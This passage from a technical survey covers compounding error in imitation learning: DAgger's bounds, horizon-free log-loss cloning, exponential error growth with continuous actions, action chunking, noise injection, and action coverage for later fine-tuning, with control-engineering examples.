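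The linear bound applies to any policy with a low error rate in its own states, and DAgger is a way to find one. After each round, it fits the policy that does best on all the data so far. When the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl with one lowest point, these policies do nearly as well on average as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Each policy's loss is measured on the states it visited itself, so at least one of them must do well in its own states. Ross and colleagues' bound for that policy is uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error of the best single policy over the states from all N rounds. The bound requires on the order of uT rounds with unlimited data per round, up to logarithmic factors. With a few episodes per round, it requires on the order of u²T² rounds, or 90,000 for u = 3 and T = 100 before any constants.

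Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity condition in their weights. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) proves that the condition cannot be dropped for classification errors, because a learner that must pick one policy from a fixed class in each round may never do as well as the best policy in hindsight. The paper's algorithms avoid this by randomizing among several policies. ε_N is also not guaranteed to be small, because a policy that fits the expert well on a narrow set of states may fit it poorly on a wider one.

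### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a linear policy learned to steer from a small image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. When the policy trained only on the person's laps, more data did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were similar and contained little about recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. One of the 2010 remedies, which mixes policies at random, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

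In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly, and the policy chose which of four buttons to press. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario right up against one. A policy trained only on those recordings sometimes got stuck there, and more recordings did not help. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger's policy covered 2,980 on average. The average rose to 3,030 when the planner made half the decisions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, possibly because this produced fewer examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

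The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the policy read a word letter by letter. Accuracy was 82 percent when the policy read each letter separately, and 83.6 percent when it also used the previous letter and was always given the correct one in training. DAgger raised accuracy to 85.5 percent. A wrong letter affects only one part of the next input, so DAgger has little to correct.

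The game results are good evidence that missing recovery examples can limit a clone's performance, but the policies were simple linear ones that probably could not reproduce their experts. The Mario planner also had the full state of the game, while the policy saw only a description of the screen. The theorem's count of exact errors does not cover the racing result, though the two are often presented together, because the steering was a continuous value fitted by squared error.

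### Cloning without a penalty for the horizon

For over a decade the comparison between T²ε and uTε was the standard argument for querying the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary cloning with the log-loss can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. Their main result assumes that

- the expert is deterministic and belongs to the class Π of policies that the learner can represent;
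- the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R;
- the size of the class, measured by log|Π|, does not grow with the horizon, as is usual when one network with the same weights acts at every step.

With n demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ, the clone then satisfies

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_\theta)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon T does not appear in this formula. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, R = 1 and longer episodes require no more demonstrations. If every step can earn up to 1, R = T and the loss grows linearly with T, whereas the older analysis of cloning gave T² log|Π|/n.

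The proof counts errors by episode instead of by step. Let ρ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control, and a low ρ on the expert's recordings means a low ρ in the clone's own episodes. The loss is zero in an episode without a disagreement and at most R in any other, so the expected loss per episode is at most Rρ. Minimizing the log-loss selects the policy that makes the recorded episodes, each taken as a whole, most probable, and this reduces ρ at a rate of log|Π|/n.

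The quadratic bound is still correct, but ε doesn't measure how the errors cluster. Take ε = 0.001, T = 100 and R = 100. If one demonstration in ten contains a single disagreement, ρ is 0.1 and the loss can be 10. If instead one demonstration in a thousand contains a disagreement at every step, ε is the same, but ρ is 0.001 and the loss is at most 0.1.

For a class of a million policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 10 percent of R, whether the episode has 100 steps or 10,000. A network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each can represent far more policies, and for it the same formula gives about 9 million demonstrations. The result is therefore useful for understanding how the requirement scales, but much less useful for planning how many recordings to make.

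Foster and colleagues show that using the number of wrong actions as the loss gives a guarantee similar to that of the log-loss if every policy in the class is deterministic and the clone matches all the recordings exactly. But if training stops slightly short of the best fit, the extra dependence on the horizon can return, whereas the log-loss guarantee weakens only gradually.

In their experiments, each clone had the same network design as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert always averaged 1. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the clone's loss hardly depended on the horizon, and in the Atari game BeamRider it fell slightly as episodes got longer. But they compared equal numbers of episodes, so the 500-step clones had ten times as many recorded states as the 50-step ones.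 Loss did grow with the horizon in the task of correctly closing a sequence of brackets, because longer sequences require a more complex policy.

Once fine-tuning begins, exploration makes a deviation almost certain in any long episode. Rρ is then nearly R, so none of this protects the cloned policy.

### When querying the expert still pays

Foster and colleagues also proved that no method, even one that queries the expert, can improve on log-loss cloning on every problem that meets their assumptions. They constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where every method loses at least on the order of T/n, even though recovering from an error adds a loss of only 1. Quadratic growth alone therefore no longer justifies DAgger. The case for it now depends on whether the assumptions hold and on which resource the engineer wants to save.

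The assumption most likely to fail in process control is that the learner can represent the expert. It fails, for example, when a network is trained to copy a PID controller but doesn't see past errors. If the best available policy still errs at a rate ε, Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning with a loss that counts wrong actions includes a term of order RTε, which is T²ε when every step carries a reward. The original argument for querying the expert then applies again, provided that the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss of reward and the best policy's error stays low in the states the learner visits.

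Changing the loss function does not fully solve this. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measured the difference between the expert's and the clone's distributions over whole episodes. With log-loss cloning, this difference can be larger than for the best policy in the class by a factor proportional to T, and in bad cases by more. They proved that any method that fits the policy one step at a time has a factor of this order, including some methods that query the expert. Their example uses a mismatch of only 2^{−T}, so it is unclear how often the barrier matters when the mismatch is larger. A different estimator avoids the factor but takes too much computation to be practical.

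Querying can also reduce the number of labels needed. Foster and colleagues count whole episodes, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the states that the expert labels. Their version of DAgger runs the current policy and asks the expert to label one randomly chosen state from each episode. After N labels, its loss is at most on the order of uT log|Π|/N. If a query costs C_q times as much as a recorded action, cloning on the same budget has a guarantee of RT log|Π|/(C_q N). The guarantee for querying is better when C_q is well below R/u. For an episode worth up to R = 1,000 with a recovery cost of u = 10, this ratio is 100, so a query could cost many times as much as a recorded action and still be worthwhile.

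Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated robots with 1,000-step episodes. On several, querying matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the advantage was smaller on the easier Ant and Hopper tasks. Comparing the methods by number of labels favors querying, because it leaves out the new run of the learner's policy that each label requires. On a real plant, these runs may cost more than the labels, especially while the policy is still poor.

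Errors in the recordings can make the advantage far larger. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose action is replaced by a random one with probability η at each step. The learner's aim is to match the expert without the noise. Recordings from a plant where operators sometimes override the controller might resemble this. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs can grow roughly as (1 − η)^{−T} for an episode of T steps. At η = 0.05, this factor is about 170 for 100 steps and more than 100 billion for 500. Almost no long recording is free of errors, so the states that the noise-free expert would reach late in an episode may never appear in the data. A learner that runs its own, cleaner policy can reach those states and ask the expert about them. If the noise is known, the number of rounds it needs grows only with the square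 of the horizon.

The experiments used language models on arithmetic and mathematical word problems. Querying did about as well as cloning when the teacher was clean and much better when it was noisy. Language-model training has become a main use of the idea. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, a 2026 paper, applies the original method by having a teacher label the states that a student model reaches.

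### The shared premise of exact matching

All these guarantees require the learner to match the expert's exact action with high probability. The quadratic and linear bounds count every disagreement as an error, however slight, and ρ counts every episode that contains a disagreement. The later papers compare probability distributions over actions, but for a deterministic expert this comparison still depends only on the probability that the learner picks the expert's exact action.

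When actions come from a finite list, it is natural to assume that the network can match the controller's action exactly. If the controller sets the heater to low and the network gives that setting a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, choosing the most probable setting still sets the heater to low, so the network's small error has no effect on the next state. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that exact matching is feasible for discrete actions but not for a deterministic expert whose actions are continuous.

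## Compounding error with continuous actions: exponential growth

If a controller opens a valve to 41.37 percent and the clone opens it to 41.36 percent, this counts as a full error under the guarantees for discrete actions, although the difference hardly affects the plant. With continuous actions, a clone makes errors like this at almost every step.

Simchowitz and colleagues study a very easy learning problem, in which the learner sees the exact values of a function at n random points between 0 and 1, and the function's slope is at most 1. They prove that the learner's root-mean-square error can be as small as about 1/n, but that in the worst case its probability of giving exactly the right value at a new random point is zero, however large n is. The proof uses sums of more than n waves with random heights. The n measurements leave at least one combination of heights undetermined, so at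 almost every new point the function could still take a continuous range of values, and no single guess has a positive probability of being right.

With 1,000 samples, the policy's typical error can therefore be around 0.001 while its actions never exactly match the controller's, which counts as an error rate of 100 percent. At that rate the quadratic bound exceeds the largest possible cost, and the log-loss result guarantees nothing either. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matching possible again, but the rounding error remains and can grow over the episode.

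A useful guarantee has to measure errors by their size. Let Λ be the most that the total future reward can change per unit of change in one action, if the clone is in control from the next step on. Then

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_\theta)\;\le\;\Lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi_E}\big\|\mu_\theta(s_t)-\pi_E(s_t)\big\|$$

If the action errors over an episode add up to 0.02 and Λ is 10, the clone loses at most 0.2. The errors are measured only in states the expert visits, so engineers can estimate their sum from held-out recordings. They cannot estimate Λ from those recordings because it depends on what the clone does after an error.

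### Exponential incremental stability

Control theory has a strict definition of a system in which errors fade. As in the scalar example, let x be the state and u the action. Run the system twice, once with states x_t and actions u_t and once with states x'_t and actions u'_t. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants β ≥ 1 and 0 < λ < 1 such that, for every such pair of runs,

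$$\|x_t-x'_t\|\;\le\;\beta\lambda^{t}\,\|x_0-x'_0\|+\beta\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\lambda^{\,t-1-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

The first term is the effect of starting in different states, and the second is the effect of taking different actions. Both shrink by the factor λ at each step. A single action error of size δ therefore adds at most βδ/(1 − λ) to the sum of all later gaps, however long the episode lasts.

A system is open-loop stable if it has this property when the actions are fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable if it has the property when a controller chooses the actions, in which case u is a disturbance added to the controller's action. The scalar example is closed-loop stable with β = 1 and λ = 0.3, but not open-loop stable, because its deviations grow when no controller corrects them.

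If the system is stable when the clone controls it, and the clone's action changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, then Λ is at most β(2 + L)/(1 − λ). This bound does not depend on the horizon, so the clone's errors do not compound. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a clone can fail to keep the system stable even if the system is open-loop stable, the expert also keeps it stable and the clone matches the expert closely in the recorded states.

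### Two systems with identical demonstrations

Their counterexample is a pair of linear systems with two state variables, y and z. System i follows x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + u_t, and its expert applies u_t = K_i x_t. The example has one adjustable parameter, μ, and at μ = 0.4 the matrices are

$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}1.4&0.6\\-0.6&0.2\end{bmatrix},\quad K_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1.4&-0.6\\0.6&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{bmatrix}-0.9&0.6\\0&0.2\end{bmatrix},\quad K_2=\begin{bmatrix}0.9&-0.6\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

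Both systems are stable without control. In system 2, a deviation in y changes sign and shrinks by 10 percent at each step. In system 1, y would grow by 40 percent per step if z stayed at zero, but a positive y makes z negative, which then pulls y back. A deviation of 1 in y rises to about 1.66 before it decays.

Each expert also keeps its own system stable, because the matrix A_i + K_i brings y to zero in one step and shrinks z by 80 percent per step.

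If every demonstration starts with y = 0, then y stays at zero, z shrinks by 80 percent per step, and the expert applies −0.6z to the first variable and nothing to the second. The two systems produce identical recordings, so no learning method can tell from the recordings which system it is learning from.

A linear clone that matches these recordings must have the form

$$\hat K=\begin{bmatrix}p&-0.6\\q&0\end{bmatrix}$$

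where the recordings say nothing about p and q. With this clone in charge, each step multiplies y by 1.4 + p in system 1 and by p − 0.9 in system 2. The two factors always differ by 2.3, so at least one of them has a size of 1.15 or more. The table shows four choices of p and how long an error of 0.001 in y takes to reach 1 in the worse of the two systems.

| p | Factor in system 1 | Factor in system 2 | Steps from 0.001 to 1 |
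|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (expert 1) | 0 | −2.3 | 9 |
| −0.25 (best compromise) | 1.15 | −1.15 | 50 |
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.9 | 21 |
| 0.9 (expert 2) | 2.3 | 0 | 9 |

Simchowitz and colleagues state a slightly lower growth rate, 1.10 per step, which is enough for their proof.

In system 1, the −0.6z term in the demonstrated action cancels the effect of z on y, which had kept y in check. The clone must then correct y, but the recordings contain no examples of that correction. Taking no action would keep both systems stable, but it differs from the recorded action by 0.6|z|, so no method that fits the recordings will learn it.

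Cloning also fails to find the best compromise, because y is zero in every recording. This means p has no effect on the loss, and gradient descent leaves it at its initial value. If the loss includes a small penalty on large weights, as is common, p drifts to zero. A p of zero is safe in system 2 but makes y grow by 40 percent per step in system 1.

### How fast errors grow, and under what conditions

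A linear clone in this example can match the recordings exactly, and it then never leaves y = 0, so there is no first error to grow. For the general proof, Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region of the state space, where half of the episodes start. The expert's action in this region is a nonlinear function of the state that brings the system to zero in one step. A clone can only approximate this function from n demonstrations, so it lands slightly off zero in y, and the error then grows as in the table.

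Their main theorem concerns simple policies. These respond only to the current state, their average action varies smoothly with it, and their noise, if any, is the same in every state. A network trained with squared error usually fits this description, and so does a normal distribution with a fixed spread, a common starting point for fine-tuning. The theorem describes a family of systems with smooth, deterministic experts, where every system is stable both alone and with its expert. Some method can bring the total action error on the expert's states down to order

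$$\varepsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$$

where k is the number of inputs to the nonlinear function and s measures its smoothness. But for every method that returns a simple policy, there is a system in the family where the extra cost is at least

$$c\,\min\Big\{1.05^{\,T}\,\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}$$

Here c is a constant, L limits how fast the policy's average action can change with the state, and M limits how fast that rate can itself change. The cost grows until it reaches the second term, which is lower for policies that can change more abruptly with the state.

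An error that grows by a factor of 1.05 per step grows by a factor of about 131 over 100 steps. With s = 2 and k = 4, halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations, so offsetting 100 more steps of growth would take about 17,000 times as many.

The theorem applies however the method uses the recordings, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recorded data alone. Knowing the cost function doesn't help, because the cost is the same in every system of the family. A companion result shows that the large errors occur with at least a fixed probability, so they are not confined to rare episodes. For a broader class of random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker result. Under a measure that gives more weight to rare, large errors, the cost either grows exponentially or falls more slowly than the cloning error as demonstrations are added.

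The worst case is more severe if the system may be unstable without control, even when the expert keeps it stable. Any method, including one whose policy remembers the whole episode, then has an extra cost of at least c·min{2^T ε_n, 1} on some system. The proof requires a number of state variables that grows with the logarithm of the horizon. For 50-step episodes it requires at least 37, which a chemical plant can easily have. These are worst cases, though, and the extra cost on a particular plant may be far lower.

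Exponential growth disappears when the expert's states are well spread. Roughly, this means that at every step after the first, the states have a smooth probability density over a region, with nearly all of the probability well inside the region's edge. Under this condition, if the expert keeps the system stable, both policies are smooth, and the cloning error on the recordings is small enough, the clone's performance gap to the expert grows only linearly with the horizon. This holds even if the system is unstable without control.

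*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) proves a related result for linear systems. If the expert's states vary by some minimum amount in every direction, a linear clone with a small enough loss keeps the system stable over any horizon. The demonstrations in the two-system example do not vary in y, so they fail this condition. A good controller in a simulator with little disturbance can also produce recordings with little or no variation in some directions, while disturbances on a real plant may supply some of the missing variation.

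### Falling loss and rising cost

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested several kinds of clone on a four-dimensional version of system 1 with μ = 1/8, where errors grow more slowly. Each clone trained on 8,192 demonstrations and ran for up to 32 steps. They measured failure by the largest deviation in y, which the expert keeps at zero.

For an ordinary clone trained with squared error, this deviation increased during training while the loss on held-out recordings fell, so engineers who stopped training when that loss was lowest would have picked one of the worse versions. The deviation also grew with the number of steps.

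Over the longer runs, random actions produced a smaller deviation than any of the learned policies. Random actions do not respond to the state, so the system's own stability keeps their effects from accumulating. The comparison shows that the clone's feedback caused the harm, since the system deviated less without feedback.

### Action chunking

Robotics researchers often use action chunking, in which they train a policy to predict several future actions from one observation and execute them in a row before observing again. In the same simulations, the error of policies that used action chunking did not grow exponentially.

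The two-system example shows how chunking can help. Suppose a clone has learned to plan for system 1 but is running system 2, and y deviates by δ. If the clone acts one step at a time, it multiplies the deviation by −2.3 at every step. If it plans a chunk of 20 actions, the first is the one that would bring system 1 to zero, and the other 19 are zero. In system 2, the first action makes y overshoot to −2.3δ. The deviation peaks at 2.43δ one step later, then shrinks to about 0.35δ by the end of the chunk because the system is stable on its own. If a clone that plans for system 2 runs system 1, the deviation peaks at about 3.1δ and ends at about 0.38δ. In both cases, the next chunk starts with a deviation smaller than δ.

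Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that action chunking works for open-loop stable systems in general. The squared deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. The chunk must exceed a minimum length, which grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants. They also assume that the clone's plan would stabilize some model of the system, though not necessarily the right one. Ordinary training does not guarantee that this assumption holds.

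The theory was tested on a deterministic policy cloned for a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool. Success improved sharply when the arm executed slightly longer chunks of predicted actions. Predicting many actions but executing only the first did not bring the same benefit.

Chunking increases error when the system is unstable without control. In the scalar example, a deviation at the start of a 20-step chunk would grow about 38-fold by the end if the planned actions did not correct it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Robot arms are better suited to chunking because their policies usually output target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to each target. Chunking would probably also suit a policy that sends set points to well-tuned PID loops, but not one that directly moves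 the valves of an unstable reactor.

Two papers from 2026 dispute how much of chunking's success in robotics comes from limiting compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that human demonstrators rely on memory that the policy lacks. A person may pause before inserting a part, and a policy that sees only the last two images cannot tell how long it has paused. Executing a chunk of actions gets the policy past the pause.

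Zeng and colleagues compared human demonstrations with those of a scripted expert that used only information available to the policy. On all four simulated tasks, policies trained on the scripted expert did best when they executed one action at a time. When the researchers added hidden pauses and repeated movements to the script for a furniture assembly task, longer chunks of actions worked better again. Compounding error mattered most when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the scripted expert, chunks of four actions worked best, but with 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, compounding error had only a slight effect. A longer history also removed the need for long chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations that contained hidden pauses, policies with a long history and short chunks succeeded 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent for the best policy with a short history.

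In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) give compounding error a larger role but find that it can be reduced without chunks. On 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, a policy that chose a single action at each step from an observation several steps old did as well as one that executed chunks. In other settings, they found a further benefit of chunking, which they compare to averaging several models.

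These findings conflict with Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging result, where chunking helped even though the expert had no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the small dataset, or to the removal of failed episodes from an expert that succeeded only about 70 percent of the time. The remedy for a cloned controller should depend on the source of the problem. A copy of a PID controller that doesn't receive past errors as input needs more history. A copy of a predictive controller that receives the full state and has plenty of data may gain little from chunks, but chunks are worth trying when demonstrations are few and the plant is stable.

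### Diffusion policies and the role of randomness

Diffusion policies also did better than ordinary clones in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, even when they executed one action at a time. One possible reason is that their randomness can vary with the state, so they are not simple policies in the theorem's sense.

The two-system example shows how such randomness could help. Suppose that at each step the policy picks p = −1.4 or p = 0.9 with equal probability. In either system, one of these values brings y to zero and the other multiplies its size by 2.3. After five steps, y has reached zero in about 97 percent of episodes and is 64 times as large as at the start in the other 3 percent. The average deviation still grows by 15 percent per step, but if the penalty for an episode has an upper limit, a small chance of a large deviation is much better than a large deviation every time. Alternating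 between the two values works even better here, since y reaches zero within two steps in both systems. Alternating requires the time step as an input, so the theorem does not cover it either.

This mechanism probably does not explain why diffusion policies succeed on real robot tasks. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested flow policies, close relatives of diffusion policies. On the tool-hanging task, a flow policy succeeded 80 percent of the time with random starting noise and 78 percent of the time with that noise set to zero. If randomness were protecting the robot from compounding error, removing it should have lowered the success rate more.

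Across 28 benchmarks, networks of the same design trained with squared error usually matched the flow policies. The exceptions were a few tasks that demand high precision, such as tool hanging, where average success was 78 percent for flow policies and 58 percent for squared error. Part of this gap remained, at 72 percent against 64 percent, when Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with those of a deterministic policy, so human inconsistency cannot fully explain it.

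They trace the advantage to computing the action in several steps, with training targets for each step and added noise during training. A much simpler policy, with only two steps and no randomness when it runs, performed about as well. In unfamiliar situations, policies of this kind tend to produce actions like those in the demonstrations. That can limit the damage from an error, but it isn't guaranteed to, and it cannot supply a correction that the demonstrations lack.

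### Noise during the demonstrations

A more direct remedy is to make the expert demonstrate the missing corrections. Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's actions while it controls the system:

1. The expert computes its action π_E(x_t) for the current state.
2. The system receives π_E(x_t) + σz_t, where z_t is random with a length of at most 1 and σ sets the size of the noise.
3. The dataset records the state and the expert's intended action, without the noise.

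In the two-system example, noise on the first action moves y away from zero, and the expert responds with −1.4y in system 1 or 0.9y in system 2. With linear systems and exact recordings, one response is enough to determine p. A clone trained on these recordings would stabilize the right system.

The method works even when the system is unstable without control, as long as the expert stabilizes it and the expert, the clone and the dynamics are all smooth. Suppose that half of the demonstrations include noise and half do not. Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared deviation of the clone's path from the expert's, with the deviation at each step capped at 1, satisfies

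$$E_{\text{path}}\;\le\;c\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,E_{\text{demo}}$$

where E_demo is the squared error on the mixed demonstrations. The path error grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. Halving the noise makes the bound four times as large, so σ should be as large as the smoothness of the system and the policies allows.

A clone's errors affect the system only through its actions, so noise in the actions pushes the system in the same directions as the errors do. It also produces the most data in the directions where the system amplifies errors most. The noise therefore does not have to reach every possible state.

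The clean half of the demonstrations also matters, because noise shifts the average path in a nonlinear system, and a clone trained only on noisy episodes may be inaccurate on the path it should follow. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues found that the exact share of clean episodes made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. Recording the intended actions was essential, because at a large noise level, clones trained on those actions improved while clones trained on the noisy actions failed badly.

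On the same robot, one round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger, which needs the expert again after every round. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies were so poor that the states they reached were of little use.

These were simulations, where added noise does no harm. On a real plant, the noise disturbs production while demonstrations are being recorded, although a competent controller corrects the disturbances throughout. The theorem assumes smoothness, but a predictive controller's actions can change abruptly when a constraint becomes active. Where engineers can accept the noise, it should also help with fine-tuning. Exploration disturbs the actions too, so demonstrations recorded with noise of a similar size would already include many of the states that exploration reaches.

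### What interaction can repair

The lower bounds depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If it knew them, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable, and exponential growth would not occur. Engineers who copy an LQR or predictive controller usually have at least an approximate model, so they can check a clone before using it. In the two-system example, they would calculate 1.4 + p or p − 0.9 to see whether the clone was safe. The check is less reliable when the model is inaccurate, and it can be difficult for a nonlinear plant with a large network.

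The bounds also assume that the learner cannot interact with the system after receiving the demonstrations, but fine-tuning allows this interaction. One step with y different from zero is enough to distinguish the two linear systems, because y then changes by a different amount in each. The demonstrations don't contain this information, so the clone has to run the system to get it. With p = −0.25 and exploration noise of standard deviation 0.01 on the first action, y has a standard deviation of about 19 after 50 steps. With the right expert and the same noise, the standard deviation would stay at 0.01.

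Simchowitz and colleagues leave open what reinforcement learning can repair in such systems. Xia and colleagues partly answer this for interaction with an expert. They study a plasma whose expert controller cancels the electric field the plasma generates. A clone can make a tiny error in a wave pattern that never appears in the demonstrations, and this error grows in proportion to e^{0.257t}. Making the initial error ten times smaller delays the instability by only about nine units of time. But if the clone's actions are close to the expert's in the states the clone itself reaches, the bound on the instability grows only polynomially with time. A method similar to DAgger kept their simulated plasma stable longer than cloning did.

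That result relies on an expert who can label new states. Reward alone gives less direct information. In the two-system example, it would at least favor the right change, because bringing the growth factor closer to zero reduces the deviation. But the penalty for deviating varies enormously. Starting from y = 0.001, the squared deviations over 50 steps add up to about 3.6 with a growth factor of 1.15 and to about 0.000005 with a factor of 0.9. A few bad episodes could therefore dominate the policy updates. And if a safety system stops every bad episode at the same limit, a slightly better policy will receive nearly the same penalty in those episodes as a slightly worse one. Starting with short episodes would reduce both problems.

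Robotics researchers use reinforcement learning to correct compounding error. *REFINE-DP* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, describes two approaches. One leaves the cloned diffusion policy unchanged and trains a second policy to add corrections to its actions. The other fine-tunes the diffusion policy itself with an adapted version of PPO. Both can raise success rates, but neither has a guarantee like the one for expert queries. No one has yet proven that fine-tuning on reward can reliably remove the exponential growth in error.

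## Action coverage: when the clone never tries the action it needs

Action coverage is the extent to which the clone gives probability to every action the expert might take in a state. It matters because reinforcement learning can only make an action more likely after the policy has tried it. If the clone gives the right correction a probability of one in a million, it will probably go thousands of fine-tuning steps without trying it, and the rewards will carry no information about it.

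Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, define it exactly. A clone has coverage γ if, for every state s and every action a,

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\pi_E(a\mid s)$$

Here γ lies between 0 and 1 and is not the discount factor. If the expert takes an action on one visit in ten and γ is 0.05, the clone takes it on at least one visit in 200. In general, the clone may need 1/γ times as many tries as the expert to produce a given action.

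Good state coverage does not guarantee good action coverage. Suppose a plant operator usually responds to rising pressure by cutting the feed, but one time in fifty opens a bypass valve, which leads to a more efficient way of running the plant. There is a 67 percent chance that twenty recordings of rising pressure include no use of the bypass. In that case, a clone trained on them has many examples of high pressure but always cuts the feed. It never reaches the states beyond the bypass, so fine-tuning collects no data there.

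A single missing action in a single state reduces γ to zero. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a less strict measure for language models: the fraction of answers drawn from the training distribution that the model makes at least N times less likely than that distribution does. The paper proves that this measure determines how well best-of-N sampling works, where N answers are generated and the one with the highest reward is kept. When models were trained on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the usual measure of fit kept improving, so a falling imitation loss does not guarantee that a model is becoming easier to improve.

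### Why more trials cannot find a missing action

Wagenmaker and colleagues' central example has one state, one step and three actions. Action 1 pays nothing. One of the other two pays 1, but the learner does not know which. The expert takes action 1 with probability 1 − 4ε and each of the others with probability 2ε, so it earns 2ε on average. The chance that n demonstrations all show action 1 is

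$$(1-4\varepsilon)^n$$

For ε = 0.01, this is 82 percent with five demonstrations and still about 50 percent with 17.

A clone that copies the recorded frequencies then takes action 1 every time. Its reward is always zero, regardless of which other action is the rewarded one. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that no method can learn from such trials which action is rewarded. In one of the two versions of the task, any policy the method learns has an expected reward at least 1/2 below the best possible. A policy restricted to actions that the clone already takes cannot even match the expert's expected reward of 2ε.

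A neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be so low that the clone never tries the action in practice. Suppose the clone outputs a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the useful action is 1. The clone will sample an action within 0.1 of the useful one about once in 10^19 tries.

### The price of uniform noise

A policy that acts at random on a small share of steps will eventually try every action. However, the random actions also take the system out of the demonstrated states and lower the reward wherever the clone was already right.

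Wagenmaker and colleagues show the trade-off in a task with two actions. In half of the episodes, the policy must take the correct action at every step to earn a reward of 1. The other episodes start in one of many states, some very rare, where the expert picks at random between a good action and a slightly worse one. If a rare state appears only once in the demonstrations, with the worse action, the clone never takes the good action there.

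If the policy acts at random on 1 percent of steps, half of those random actions are wrong. The probability of completing 100 steps without a mistake is then 0.995^100, or about 61 percent, so the noise removes nearly 40 percent of the reward in half of the episodes. It also raises the probability of the missing action, but only to 0.005. The expert takes that action half the time, so γ is 0.01.

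The general result applies to tasks with S states, m actions and T steps. With n demonstrations, cloning loses at most on the order of T²S log n / n relative to the expert. If the noisy policy has to meet the same standard, uniform noise can guarantee a coverage of only about

$$\gamma\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{T^2S\log n}{n}$$

This limit gets tighter as demonstrations accumulate, because a better clone has more to lose from random actions.

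### Noise in proportion to uncertainty

Random actions do less harm in states where the recordings don't make clear what the expert would do, because the clone may well be wrong there anyway. Posterior behavioral cloning adds noise mainly in those states.

In the simplest version, the method begins by treating every way of dividing probability among the m actions as equally likely for the expert. It then updates on the recordings and averages over the possibilities that remain. If state s appears n(s) times in the demonstrations, and n(s, a) of those times with action a, the result is

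$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+m}$$

Suppose there are four possible actions and every demonstration shows the same one. Cloning gives that action probability 1 and the others 0, whether there are 3, 30 or 300 demonstrations. The posterior gives the demonstrated action 4/7 and each of the others 1/7 after 3 demonstrations, 31/34 and 1/34 after 30, and 301/304 and 1/304 after 300.

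A policy that departs from the recorded action three times in seven would be a poor choice for a real plant. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore mix only a small share of the posterior into the clone, at most 1/T for episodes of T steps. In 100-step episodes, the three untried actions together get less than 1 percent of the probability. The mixture provably has the same order of worst-case loss as plain cloning. For actions that the expert takes rarely, the mixture's coverage is about 1/(m + T), ignoring logarithms, and does not shrink as demonstrations accumulate.

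They also prove that no method with cloning's performance guarantee can have coverage much above 1/m, so the mixture is close to the best possible when T is no larger than m. Control tasks often have hundreds of steps and only a few actuators, so a better method may be possible if each actuator has few settings.

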